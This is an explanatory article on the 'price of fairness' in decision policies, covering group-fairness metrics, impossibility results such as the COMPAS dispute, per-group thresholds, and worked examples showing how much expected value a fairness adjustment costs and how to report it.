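# The price of fairness in decision policies: how much value a fairness adjustment costs and how to report it

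## Prediction-based decisions and the adjustments made for group fairness

Banks, courts, retailers and public agencies use statistical predictions to decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial at home, who receives a coupon and who gets a place in a programme. A decision policy is a rule that turns each person's features or predicted score into such a decision. Even if no one intends it, a policy can select people from one group far more often than people from another, or make more mistakes about one of the groups. Adjusting the policy to narrow the difference usually lowers its expected value, which is the average benefit minus cost that the organisation predicts from it. The price of fairness is the size of that reduction.

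### How a score becomes a decision

In lending, for example, a model uses an applicant's features, such as income and promptness in paying debts, to compute a score, and the bank lends to everyone whose score is above a threshold. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, presents an interactive simulation of such a bank, in which a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700. If an applicant repays with probability p, the bank earns an average of 300p − 700(1 − p) = 1,000p − 700 dollars by lending. This is positive only when p is above 0.7, so the threshold belongs at the score that corresponds to a 70% chance of repayment. An applicant with a 90% chance of repaying is worth $200 to the bank, one with a 75% chance is worth $50, and one with a 60% chance loses it $100. The expected value of the policy is the average of these amounts over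 all applicants, counting zero for everyone the bank turns down.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the general rule. Let B be the benefit of selecting a true case (here, a borrower who would repay), M the cost of missing a true case, T the benefit of turning away a non-case, and C the cost of selecting a non-case. Selecting a person is worthwhile whenever the probability that they are a true case is at least (T + C) / (T + B + M + C). For the simulated bank, this threshold is 700 / 1,000, or 70%. For a judge who values preventing a crime at twice the cost of detaining someone, the threshold for detention is a 50% risk by the same reasoning.

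Capacity is often limited as well. A programme with 200 places admits the 200 applicants with the highest scores, so the threshold is the score of the 200th-ranked applicant. Any adjustment at fixed capacity then consists of swaps, in which one person loses a place and another gains it.

In the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, a score does not mean the same thing for everyone. "Blue" and "orange" applicants repay equally often, but their scores follow different distributions. The most profitable pair of thresholds requires a higher score from blue applicants. A single threshold for everybody gives orange applicants fewer loans, and orange applicants who would have repaid do worse than their blue counterparts. If the bank instead lends to equal shares of both groups, blue applicants who would have repaid are the ones at a disadvantage. The bank can also set thresholds so that the same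 share of would-be repayers in each group gets loans, which in this simulation earns almost as much as lending to equal shares of both groups. Each of these policies is equal or profitable in some respect, and choosing among them requires a definition of equality.

### Five measures of group fairness

A is a person's group (a or b), Y is 1 for a true case and 0 for anyone else, D is 1 for a person the policy selects, and S is the score. Pr( · | · ) is the probability of the event before the bar among the people described after it.

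- Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, holds when the policy selects the same share of each group: Pr(D = 1 | A = a) = Pr(D = 1 | A = b).
- Equal opportunity holds when the policy selects the same share of the true cases in each group, so that recall is equal: Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).
- Predictive equality holds when the policy wrongly selects the same share of the non-cases in each group, so that false positive rates are equal: Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).
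- Equalized odds holds when both of these error conditions do: Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for y = 0 and y = 1.
- Calibration, which concerns the score and not the decision, holds when people with the same score turn out to be true cases equally often in each group: Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) for every score s.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The definition of predictive equality follows Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), who discuss pretrial detention in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. The choice between these criteria depends on whether selection harms or benefits the person selected. In pretrial detention, a "selected" defendant goes to jail, so errors most harm defendants who would not have reoffended,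 and predictive equality concerns the errors made about them. In lending, applicants want to be selected, and equal opportunity protects those who would have repaid.

Few policies reach exact equality, so analysts report a fairness gap, the difference between the two sides of the chosen equation. Equalized odds produces two differences, and *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) uses the larger. Some authors prefer a ratio for statistical parity because of the "80% rule" in the legal literature on discrimination. A policy that selects 40% of one group and 30% of the other has a gap of ten percentage points and a ratio of 0.75, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

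Hardt and colleagues object to statistical parity on two grounds. First, a bank can satisfy it by lending to the same percentage of each group, even if it chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Second, it rules out perfect decisions whenever the groups' base rates (the share of each group who are true cases) differ. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, a bank that foresaw every outcome would lend to exactly those people. It would meet equalized odds with no loss but miss statistical parity by twenty points, and it could close that gap only by refusing people who would repay or lending to people who would default.

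### Why the measures conflict

Differing base rates also set the measures against one another. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending for US courts. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that one follows from the other. Her argument is a matter of counting. In a group of N people with base rate p, a policy selects p × recall × N true cases. With each of them come, on average, (1 − precision) / precision people who are not true cases, where precision is the share of those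 selected who are. Dividing by the (1 − p)N non-cases in the group gives

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

If precision and recall are equal across groups but the base rate p is not, the false positive rates must differ. Among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's data, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If precision were 60% and recall 70% for both groups, the false positive rates would be 49% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants.

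*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a companion result for the scores themselves. It uses a strict form of calibration, in which a score of 0.3 means that 30% of the people who receive it are true cases, in each group separately. It also requires true cases to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and non-cases to have the same average score, z. Under strict calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, p, so p = px + (1 − p)z, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)z. Two different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if x = 1 and z = 0, which is perfect prediction. The paper's second theorem shows that the three conditions can hold approximately only where base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Statistical parity, which requires selecting an equal share of each group, conflicts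 with equalized odds in a similar way. A group's selection rate is p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate, so when base rates differ, a policy can meet both criteria only if it selects true cases and non-cases at the same rate.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that, outside the special cases, any risk score can reasonably be called biased, no matter who or what produced it. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the theorems mostly expose conflicts among measures that were already poor. They argue that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group, so they can differ between groups even when the policy applies one standard to every individual. On either view, a price of fairness is meaningful only if the metric is named, because adjusting the same policy for statistical parity will sacrifice a different amount of value than adjusting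 it for equal opportunity.

### Where an adjustment can enter

An organisation can adjust for group fairness by changing the training data, the training itself, or what it does with the finished scores. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications and found 123 that change the data, 212 that change the training and 56 that work on the trained model, with some using more than one approach.

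Some adjustments change the data before the model is trained. "Massaging" ranks the past cases and switches the recorded outcomes of some that lie close to the decision boundary, since relabelling borderline cases does the least harm to accuracy. It usually switches equal numbers in each direction. Reweighing leaves the records unchanged but gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they should be, such as favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group, so that errors on them count more in training.

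Training normally minimises a model's prediction error. A developer can add a penalty so that training minimises error + λ × fairness gap, where a larger λ makes the gap smaller but the predictions less accurate. Alternatively, the developer can impose a constraint that sets a maximum gap.

Adjustment after training changes the decision thresholds but not the model. For equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues showed that one fixed threshold per group is enough. The organisation picks a target recall and sets each group's threshold at the score that achieves it. Equalized odds is harder because two error rates must match across groups, which a single threshold per group usually cannot achieve. Their solution adds a lottery in groups that need one. It selects everyone above an upper threshold, no one below a lower threshold, and some of those in between at random. The resulting policy's performance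 is limited by the group for which the score predicts worst, which gives the organisation a reason to improve its predictions for that group.

The choice of adjustment often depends on what the decision maker can access. According to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), changing the data suits those who hold the training data but not necessarily the model, changing the training requires access to the model, and adjusting the outputs can be done without considering the data or the training algorithm. Setting a separate threshold for each group, however, requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. This can be a legal problem because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel noted in 2018, US courts treat government decisions based explicitly on race or gender as suspect from the start.

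Where group thresholds are available, the evidence for them is strong. In 2023 Cruz and Hardt compared them with other fairness methods, using 11,000 models and six datasets, most of them drawn from US census surveys. They took the most accurate model for each task, ignoring fairness, and then set group thresholds on its scores. At every level of the equalized-odds gap, this was at least as accurate as all the data and training methods in the comparison, though many researchers had assumed that such a simple method must waste accuracy. Earlier studies had reached other conclusions partly because they compared methods built on models of unequal quality, and partly because they held thresholds to exact equality while letting competing methods keep some of the gap. The experiments covered tabular data and measured accuracy rather than money. Theorists have constructed cases in which thresholds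 are not optimal, but Cruz and Hardt found no such case in the income, employment and insurance records they used.

### Where the phrase comes from

The term "price of fairness" predates this work and comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocation. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) introduced it for a central decision maker who divides resources among several parties. The efficient allocation maximises the sum of the parties' utilities, and the price of fairness is the share of that sum lost by choosing a fair allocation instead. The paper studies two kinds of fairness. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. Proportional fairness picks an allocation such that, if the decision maker switched to any other, the parties' percentage changes in utility would add up to zero or less.

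Suppose two firms share ten hours on a machine, and an hour is worth 10 to one firm and 2.5 to the other. Total value is highest, at 100, when the more productive firm gets all ten hours. Under max-min fairness, that firm gets two hours and the other gets eight, so each receives a value of 20. The total falls to 40, and the price of fairness is 60%, the share of the maximum total that is lost. Under proportional fairness, the firms split the time evenly, for a total of 62.5 and a price of 37.5%.

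The related literature on fair division, which covers how to split goods such as land among people who value them differently, states the price of fairness as the ratio of the highest total welfare any division can reach to the total under a fair one. Suppose 100 people share an estate, and each values the whole of it at 100. Ninety care only about area, and each of the other ten wants only a different district covering a tenth of the land. Giving the ten their districts yields a total of 1,000. Giving everyone equal plots, with the ten placed inside their own districts, yields 190. The ratio is about 5.3, a loss of 81%. Research in both fields looks mainly for the largest possible loss, and *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) continues that work.

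Machine learning researchers took up the idea around 2017, when Corbett-Davies and colleagues treated fair decisions as a problem of maximising value subject to a fairness metric, applied this to bail in Broward County, and observed that "fairness has a cost". In the allocation problems, efficiency was the sum of the recipients' own gains, and fairness described how they shared those gains. In a decision policy, the value may belong to a lender or to the public, and fairness means that rates are equal across groups. A price of fairness of 10% in one literature is therefore not comparable with a price of 10% in the other.

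## How the price is calculated

Even among studies of decision policies, a price of 10% can refer to different quantities. Some authors report an amount, others a share or a ratio, and a share depends on what they divide by. The calculation always starts from two numbers. V0 is the expected value of the best policy available without a fairness adjustment. Vf is the expected value of the best policy that keeps the fairness gap within a chosen tolerance, which may be zero. The absolute price is

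price = V0 − Vf.

*The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for organisations such as call centres and emergency departments, which choose among staffing or triage rules. Both values in the formula must come from the best policy available, one with the fairness target and one without it. If an organisation meets the target with a worse policy than it could have chosen, it loses more value than the target requires. The price cannot be negative if the analyst uses the same predictions and the same definition of value for both numbers, because every policy that meets the target was also available without it.

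### A worked example

A training programme has 200 places and 1,000 applicants, and a model predicts each applicant's chance of success if admitted. Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 150 have an 80% chance, 150 a 60% chance and 300 a 30% chance. Group B has 400, with 50, 100 and 250 in the same bands.

Exactly 200 applicants have an 80% chance of success, so the best policy admits them, for an expected 160 successes. Of these applicants, 150 are from group A and 50 are from group B. The selection rates are therefore 25% and 12.5%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

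With 200 places, statistical parity means admitting 20% of each group, or 120 people from group A and 80 from group B. This takes 30 swaps. Each swap replaces someone from group A who has an 80% chance of success with someone from group B who has a 60% chance, because group B has no one left with an 80% chance. Each swap loses 0.2 expected successes, so 30 swaps lower the total from 160 to 154.

Equal opportunity compares recall instead. Group A contains 300 expected true cases (120 + 90 + 90) and group B contains 175 (40 + 60 + 75). The best policy reaches 120 of the 300, or 40%, and 40 of the 175, or 22.9%. Each swap lowers recall in group A by 0.8/300, or 0.27 points, and raises it in group B by 0.6/175, or 0.34 points. This narrows the 17.1-point gap by 0.61 points, so about 28 swaps close it. Group A then has 122 places and group B has 78, recall is about 32.5% in both, and the expected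 number of successes is 154.4.

| Policy | Places (A / B) | Expected successes | Selection-rate gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 150 / 50 | 160 | 12.5 points | 17.1 points |
| Equal opportunity | 122 / 78 | 154.4 | 0.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Statistical parity | 120 / 80 | 154 | 0 | 1.1 points, in favour of B |
| Lottery among all applicants | 120 / 80 on average | 95 | 0 | 0 |

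The same arithmetic applies to any policy with a fixed number of places. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) defines the cost of fairness as the share of people swapped multiplied by the average loss per swap. Under statistical parity, 3% of applicants are swapped and each swap loses 0.2 successes on average, so the cost is 0.006 successes per applicant, or 6 per 1,000 applicants.

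The example assumes that the predicted chances are correct. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, mostly make the same assumption in their theory of capacity-limited allocation, and they note that it lets an analyst adjust a policy without collecting new outcomes. They also warn that the error can be large if the predictor is badly calibrated. Suppose the applicants in group B with a predicted 60% chance actually succeed 70% of the time. Each swap then loses 0.1 successes, and the true price of parity is 3 successes instead of 6.

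### The choice of denominator

Let a success be worth $1,000 and a place cost $300. Statistical parity then has an absolute price of $6,000. Most readers will want to know whether that is a lot, which calls for the relative price:

relative price = 1 − Vf/V0.

*The Price of Fairness* introduced the idea in this form, for resource allocation. In the training programme, the price has at least three defensible values.

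- Gross value counts only the successes. It falls from $160,000 to $154,000, a loss of 3.75%.
- Net value subtracts the $60,000 that the places cost. It falls from $100,000 to $94,000, a loss of 6%.
- The gain over random allocation subtracts what a lottery would achieve. Applicants succeed 47.5% of the time on average, so a lottery for 200 places yields 95 successes. The best policy adds 65 to that and the adjusted policy adds 59, a loss of 9.2%.

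The $6,000 is the same whichever zero point is used. Zero can be set at a programme in which nobody succeeds, no programme at all, or a programme that ignores its predictions. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), which compares welfare losses across allocation problems, makes the general point that the arbitrary zero of a utility scale is a concern when bounding inefficiency.

A percentage of net value is especially sensitive to the cost of a place. If a place cost $600 instead of $300, V0 would be $40,000, and the same $6,000 would be 15% of it. As V0 approaches zero, the percentage grows without limit, even if the adjustment still costs $6,000. Published figures use different bases. Bachmat and Livni Navon measure value by the number of true positives, a gross measure. Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh (2025), in *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints*, study hiring and subtract the cost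 of interviews, so their relative price is a share of net value. A percentage therefore needs its denominator next to it, and preferably the absolute amount as well. For a programme deciding whether it can afford an adjustment, net value is usually the relevant base. Dividing by the gain over a lottery measures something narrower, the share of the benefit of using predictions that the adjustment gives up.

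Some authors report a ratio. Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, define the price as V0/Vf, and Bachmat and Livni Navon use the same ratio as their "multiplicative" price. For statistical parity in the example it is 160/154, or 1.039 on gross value. It converts to a share by

relative price = 1 − 1/ratio,

so a ratio of 1.039 is a loss of 3.75%, and a ratio of 2 is a loss of half. *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning* (2023) turns the fraction upside down and divides constrained revenue by unconstrained revenue, so that a figure close to one means a cheap constraint. A reported "0.96" can thus mean that the organisation keeps 96% of its value or that it loses 96%, depending on the convention.

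### One population or the worst possible one

All these figures describe a single population. Theorists often ask a different question: how large could the price be in any population? Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, define it as

price of fairness = max over I of (1 − Vf(I)/V0(I)),

where an instance I specifies the score distributions, the group sizes, the chances of success and the payoffs.

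The training programme shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose the group sizes, the 200 places and statistical parity stay the same, but the chances of success can take any values. The loss is greatest when everybody in group B would succeed and nobody in group A would. The best policy then gives all the places to group B and gets 200 successes, while parity gives group B only 80 places and gets 80 successes. The loss is 60% of gross value, compared with 3.75% in the original population. It cannot be larger, because the best 80 people in group B always provide at least 80/200 of the value the unadjusted policy obtained from that group, and the best 120 in group A provide at least 120/200 of the value it obtained from theirs, so Vf is never below 40% of V0.

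Elzayn and colleagues calculated both kinds of price in 2018 for police officers assigned to districts. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between districts in the chance that police catch an offender. For officers who stop people at random within a district, they derived a worst-case ratio that, when no gap is allowed, equals the total population divided by the size of the group with the highest crime rate. With the group sizes above, the ratio is 1,000/400, or 2.5, the same 60% loss. They also computed the price from crimes reported in 21 Philadelphia districts between 2006 and 2016, assuming that officers catch as many offenders as their numbers allow. With 50 officers, there was no loss when a gap of ten percentage points was allowed, and with 400 officers, four points was enough. The two results can't be compared directly because they rest on different assumptions about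 policing, but the Philadelphia results show that a large worst-case bound is a poor guide to the price in a particular city.

Later theoretical work has found more severe worst cases, with losses approaching 100% in Jabbari and Wang's single-round model. Worst-case results are useful as guarantees when an organisation must commit to a fairness rule before it has data. Once it has data, it can calculate its own V0 and Vf.

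### The marginal price and the frontier

An organisation that closes only part of a gap needs to know the marginal price, which is the cost of the next step. In the example, each swap moves one place from group A to group B and loses 0.2 successes worth $1,000 each, so the marginal price is $200 per place moved. A swap lowers group A's selection rate by 1/600 and raises group B's by 1/400, which narrows the gap by 0.417 percentage points. The marginal price is therefore $200/0.417, or $480 per percentage point. Closing all 12.5 points at that rate costs $6,000, as before.

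The same $200 swap closes the gap in recall by 0.61 points, at a price of $328 per point. Marginal prices per point are comparable only within one metric, because each metric's points are a different unit, so this figure does not show that equal opportunity is cheaper.

In constrained optimisation, the marginal price is the Lagrange multiplier on the fairness constraint. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) calls it the "shadow price", meaning the improvement the decision maker would get from loosening the constraint very slightly. If V(g) is the highest value achievable with a gap of at most g, the marginal price is the slope of V at g.

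Aminian and colleagues show that the decision maker can also use this number to run the adjusted policy. To hire equal expected numbers from two groups, the decision maker need only subtract a fixed amount from the value of every candidate in one group, add the same amount for every candidate in the other, and then search as if there were no constraint. The order of candidates within each group stays the same. In the training programme, the amount is $100. An applicant from group A with an 80% chance drops from $800 to $700, and one from group B with a 60% chance rises from $600 to $700. The $200 difference between their original values is the marginal price. The 50 strongest applicants from group B now come first, and everyone competing for the other 150 places is tied at $700. Breaking ties in favour of group A with probability 0.7 and in favour of group B with probability 0.3 gives the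 groups 120 and 80 places on average. A programme that admits only one cohort can assign those numbers directly.

Partial adjustments trace the frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both value and fairness. The selection-rate gap is 8.3 points and net value is $98,000 after 10 swaps, 4.2 points and $96,000 after 20, and zero and $94,000 after 30. On a graph of net value against the gap, these policies lie on a straight line from $94,000 at a gap of zero to $100,000 at 12.5 points.

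Many policies lie below the line. A lottery among all applicants also achieves statistical parity, but its net value is only $35,000. If the programme instead picks its 120 people from group A by score and its 80 from group B at random, the carelessness that Hardt and colleagues warned of, it can expect 96 + 35 = 131 successes and a net value of $71,000. Of the $29,000 lost, $6,000 is the price of fairness, and the programme could recover the other $23,000 by selecting better within group B.

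The frontier is straight here only because every swap costs the same. If only 20 of the 100 people in group B had a 60% chance and the other 80 had a 30% chance, the last ten swaps would each replace someone with an 80% chance with someone with a 30% chance, at a cost of $500 per swap, or $1,200 per percentage point. Closing the first two thirds of the gap would cost $4,000, and closing the final third would cost $5,000. For statistical parity at fixed capacity, the marginal price never falls as the gap narrows, because the organisation makes the cheapest swaps first. An average price per point hides any increase in the marginal price, whereas an organisation that sees the whole frontier may decide to stop where the price rises.

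Real frontiers also have steps. When Elzayn and colleagues traced theirs by varying the tolerated gap, value jumped at certain tolerances because a police force cannot divide an officer between districts. At very small tolerances, sometimes no allocation qualified, which makes V0/Vf infinite, so they plotted its inverse.

Near a tolerance at which the best policy changes, an organisation may also struggle to tell which policies qualify. Liu and colleagues define a separate "implementation cost" as the number of observations needed to verify fairness and identify the best fair policy with a given reliability. Near such a tolerance, this number grows with the inverse square of the distance to it, so halving the distance requires about four times as many observations. Two metrics can have the same price but need very different amounts of data. For example, a hospital might arrive at the same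 triage rule by equalising average waits or the longest waits, but extreme waits are rare and take much more data to estimate. V0 − Vf treats both values as known, so it does not include the implementation cost.

### Why a change in accuracy is not a change in value

Accuracy is the share of people for whom the decision matches the outcome. When the number of places is fixed, each lost success adds two errors, because a non-case gets a place that a true case would have had. The 6 successes lost to statistical parity add 12 errors among 1,000 applicants, and accuracy falls from 64.5% to 63.3%. Overall recall falls by 1.3 points, from 33.7% to 32.4%, and precision by 3 points, from 80% to 77%. Goethals and colleagues explain that such figures differ because accuracy is divided by all applicants, recall by the true cases, and precision by the people selected. None of these measures accounts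 for the value of a success or the cost of a place.

With fixed capacity, ranking policies by accuracy at least puts them in the right order. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the policy with the smallest error, under any standard way of weighting the two kinds of mistake, also selects the most true cases. Once the number selected can change, accuracy and value may move in opposite directions. For example, if the simulated bank of Wattenberg and colleagues narrows a gap by lending to 100 more applicants who each have a 60% chance of repaying, it is right about the 60 who repay and wrong about the 40 who default. Refusing them all would have been right only 40 times, so the bank makes 20 more correct decisions by lending. But a default costs the bank more than a repaid loan earns, so it loses an average of $100 per loan, or $10,000 in all, and measuring only accuracy would make the adjustment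 look like an improvement.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy tracks value only if a false positive and a false negative lose the same amount of value. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers. One of the two was FAccT, which is devoted to fairness and accountability.

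Medical researchers use a measure called net benefit, which comes closer to value. It is the share of the population who are true cases and selected, minus t/(1 − t) times the share who are non-cases and selected, where t is the chance of success at which a place breaks even. In the training programme t is 0.3, since a $300 place pays for itself at a 30% chance of a $1,000 success. Net benefit is 0.16 − 0.04 × 3/7 = 0.143 for the best policy and 0.154 − 0.046 × 3/7 = 0.134 under statistical parity. Multiplying each by 1,000 applicants and by the $700 that a successful place earns after its cost recovers the net values of $100,000 and $94,000, and therefore the relative price of 6%.

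## Why separate thresholds for groups reduce expected value

In the training programme, statistical parity meant replacing people who had an 80% chance of success with people who had a 60% chance. This would never happen under a single threshold for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that a single threshold gives the highest expected value, and that the best policy under statistical parity or predictive equality generally needs a different threshold for each group.

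### The single threshold

The proof uses the example of bail. Let Y be 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released and 0 for anyone else. Let p be the probability that Y = 1 given the defendant's features X, d(X) the probability that the policy detains such a defendant, and c the cost of one detention, measured in violent crimes prevented. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, c is 0.25. The expected value of the policy is

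V(d) = E[Y d(X)] − c E[d(X)] = E[d(X)(p − c)],

where E is the average over all defendants. The last step replaces Y, which nobody knows when the judge decides, with its average among people who have the same features.

Each defendant adds p − c to the total if detained and nothing if released. The total is therefore highest when the court detains everyone whose p is above c and releases everyone else. The formula has no term for group membership, so a different threshold for any group lowers the total by releasing people whose p is above c or detaining people whose p is below it. The formula assumes that all violent crimes are equally harmful and that every detention has the same cost, and it leaves out long-term effects.

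Suppose c is 0.25, and an adjustment moves the threshold to 0.30 in one group and 0.20 in the other. A defendant from the first group with a 28% risk now goes free, which loses 0.03. A defendant from the second group with a 21% risk now goes to jail, which loses 0.04. In general,

V0 − Vf = the average of |p − c| over all defendants, counting zero for those whose decision stays the same.

Changing the decision for someone close to the original threshold therefore loses little expected value. The two changes together swap one defendant for the other and lose 0.07, the difference between their risks. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that the theorem also holds when the number of detentions is fixed. Each number corresponds to some value of c, which is the risk of the last person detained.

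### Why the best adjusted policy has a threshold for each group

Statistical parity requires the court to detain the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, the court prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each group. This sets a risk threshold for each group, and the thresholds differ if one group has a larger proportion of high-risk people.

The court still has to choose the share. Raising it slightly adds people at both thresholds, in proportion to the sizes of the groups, and is worthwhile as long as their average risk exceeds c. At the best share, the average of the two thresholds, weighted by group size, equals c. There is only one best share, because each increase adds less risky people than the one before. If the thresholds differ, one is above c and the other is below it, so the adjustment makes the policy too lenient towards the group with the higher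 threshold and too strict towards the other.

The argument is harder for predictive equality because the constraint concerns only the defendants who would not commit a violent crime. If a policy equalizes false positive rates without using thresholds, then in at least one group it must detain some people while releasing others with a higher risk. For example, it might detain one defendant with a 20% risk and release two from the same group with a 60% risk each. Detaining the first produces 0.8 expected false positives, as does detaining the other two together. The court can therefore release the first and detain the other two without changing the group's false positive rate. This prevents 1.2 expected crimes instead of 0.2 but detains one more person, so the net gain is 1 − c. The court can repeat such exchanges until nobody in the group is in jail while a riskier member is free, at which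 point the group has a threshold. The best pair of thresholds again has one above c and one below, unless both equal c.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also cover conditional statistical parity, which requires equal detention rates among people who share some "legitimate" characteristic, such as the number of prior convictions. The best policy has a separate threshold for each combination of group and characteristic. Thresholds are still optimal if the court tolerates a small gap in false positive rates. The theorem assumes that risk varies continuously, with no cluster of people at exactly the same value. If there are clusters, as in the training programme, the policy may need a lottery among the people at the threshold.

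Hardt and colleagues had already proposed group thresholds in 2016, and the theorem shows that no other kind of rule can do better under these metrics. Some earlier methods did worse. One converted each defendant's attributes into percentiles within their racial group. This achieves parity but loses value unless the court converts the risk scores instead.

### Precision parity can exclude the strongest candidates

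Under all these metrics, a group's threshold is the minimum score for selection. Precision parity, which requires the share of true cases among the people selected to be the same in every group, can turn that threshold into a maximum. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) proved this in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* for a decision maker who can choose how many people to select.

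Suppose a bank wants 45% of its borrowers in each group to repay, and loans at that rate are profitable on average. Every selection that meets the target earns the same average amount per loan, so the bank earns the most by making as many loans as it can. In one group, a third of applicants have a 30% chance of repaying, a third have a 60% chance and a third have a 90% chance. Lending to all of them would give a repayment rate of 60%, which is too high. The largest selection that averages 45% is everyone at 30% and everyone at 60%, so the bank turns away its best applicants. Including anyone at 90% would raise the average, and the bank would have to drop a larger number at 60% to compensate. This happens whenever the target precision (here 45%) is below the group's base rate (here 60%). When the target is above the base rate, the bank sets a minimum probability of repayment as usual.

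A bank would accept such a low target if the other group were much larger and had a lower base rate. In one of Baumann and colleagues' simulations, a repaid loan earns 7 and a default costs 3, so the best single threshold is 30%. The larger group has a base rate of 39%, and the smaller group, a tenth of its size, has a base rate of 60%. The best policy under precision parity lends to members of the larger group with at least a 37% chance of repaying, and to members of the smaller group with at most an 84% chance. If the groups are the same size, both thresholds are minimums again, at 44% for the group with the lower base rate and 8% for the other.

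In the COMPAS records, an adjustment worked against the group that people would expect it to help, although it did not produce a reversal. When Baumann and colleagues gave a missed reoffender ten times the weight of a wrongful detention, the best single threshold for detention was 15%. Precision parity raised the threshold to 27% for white defendants and lowered it to 5% for everyone else, so the court would detain almost all non-white defendants. An organisation can prohibit reversals by requiring that nobody lose out to a lower-scoring member of their own group, but this extra requirement may reduce the value further and cannot increase it.

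### The estimated cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) estimated the price of fairness in practice using ProPublica's records from Broward County. Their study covers 3,377 black and white defendants who either were arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years outside a correctional facility without such an arrest. They trained their own risk model on every recorded feature except race. It distinguished reoffenders slightly better than the COMPAS scores did, and adding race did not improve it.

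Every policy in the comparison detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk. For conditional statistical parity, the legitimate characteristic is the number of prior convictions, grouped into four bands. The researchers randomly split the data 100 times. For each split, they trained the model and set the thresholds on 70% of the defendants, then measured the results on the remaining 30%. They averaged the results over all the splits.

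| Adjustment | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |
| Predictive equality | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means that the single-threshold policy would have released the person. Each policy detains 300 out of 1,000 defendants, so each low-risk person in the last column replaces someone with a higher predicted risk whom the single-threshold policy would have detained. Statistical parity leads to 51 such replacements.

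Since the number of detentions is constant, their cost cancels out and the whole loss is additional crime. But the 9% is a percentage of the crime that released defendants commit, not of V0, so it is not comparable with the relative prices in the training programme. The figures also depend on a single county's records, on arrests as a measure of crime, and on the choice to detain 30%. Conditional parity loses less value partly because it is a weak constraint. If the court treated every recorded feature as legitimate, it would have no effect.

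The unadjusted policy, which applies a single threshold to everyone, detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

### How one threshold produces different error rates

These gaps arise even though the policy treats defendants with the same risk identically, whichever group they belong to. Suppose the court detains anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 25%, and every defendant has a risk of either 10% or 40%. In a group of 100 people split evenly between the two levels, the court detains 50, of whom 30 would not have reoffended. The group has 75 people who would not have reoffended, so its false positive rate is 40%. In another group of 100, only 20 people have a 40% risk. The court detains those 20, of whom 12 would not have reoffended. This group has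 84 people who would not have reoffended, so its false positive rate is 14%.

Whether a policy applies one standard depends on how it treats people at the threshold, or margin. A false positive rate also counts people far above the threshold, so it varies with the distribution of risk in the group. Economists call this infra-marginality.

The impossibility results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues depend on groups having different base rates, but infra-marginality can occur even when base rates are equal. Suppose 20% of each group would reoffend and the court detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. If everyone in one group has a 20% risk, the court detains none of them, and the group's false positive rate is zero. If a fifth of the other group has a 40% risk and the rest are below the threshold, the court detains that fifth, and the group's false positive rate is 15%.

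In a 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three further authors proved that, for almost every set of group risk distributions, no policy that maximises value satisfies statistical parity or predictive equality. "Almost every" means that a set of distributions drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem concerns exact equality, so a policy that maximises value could still leave a gap between groups that is too small to matter.

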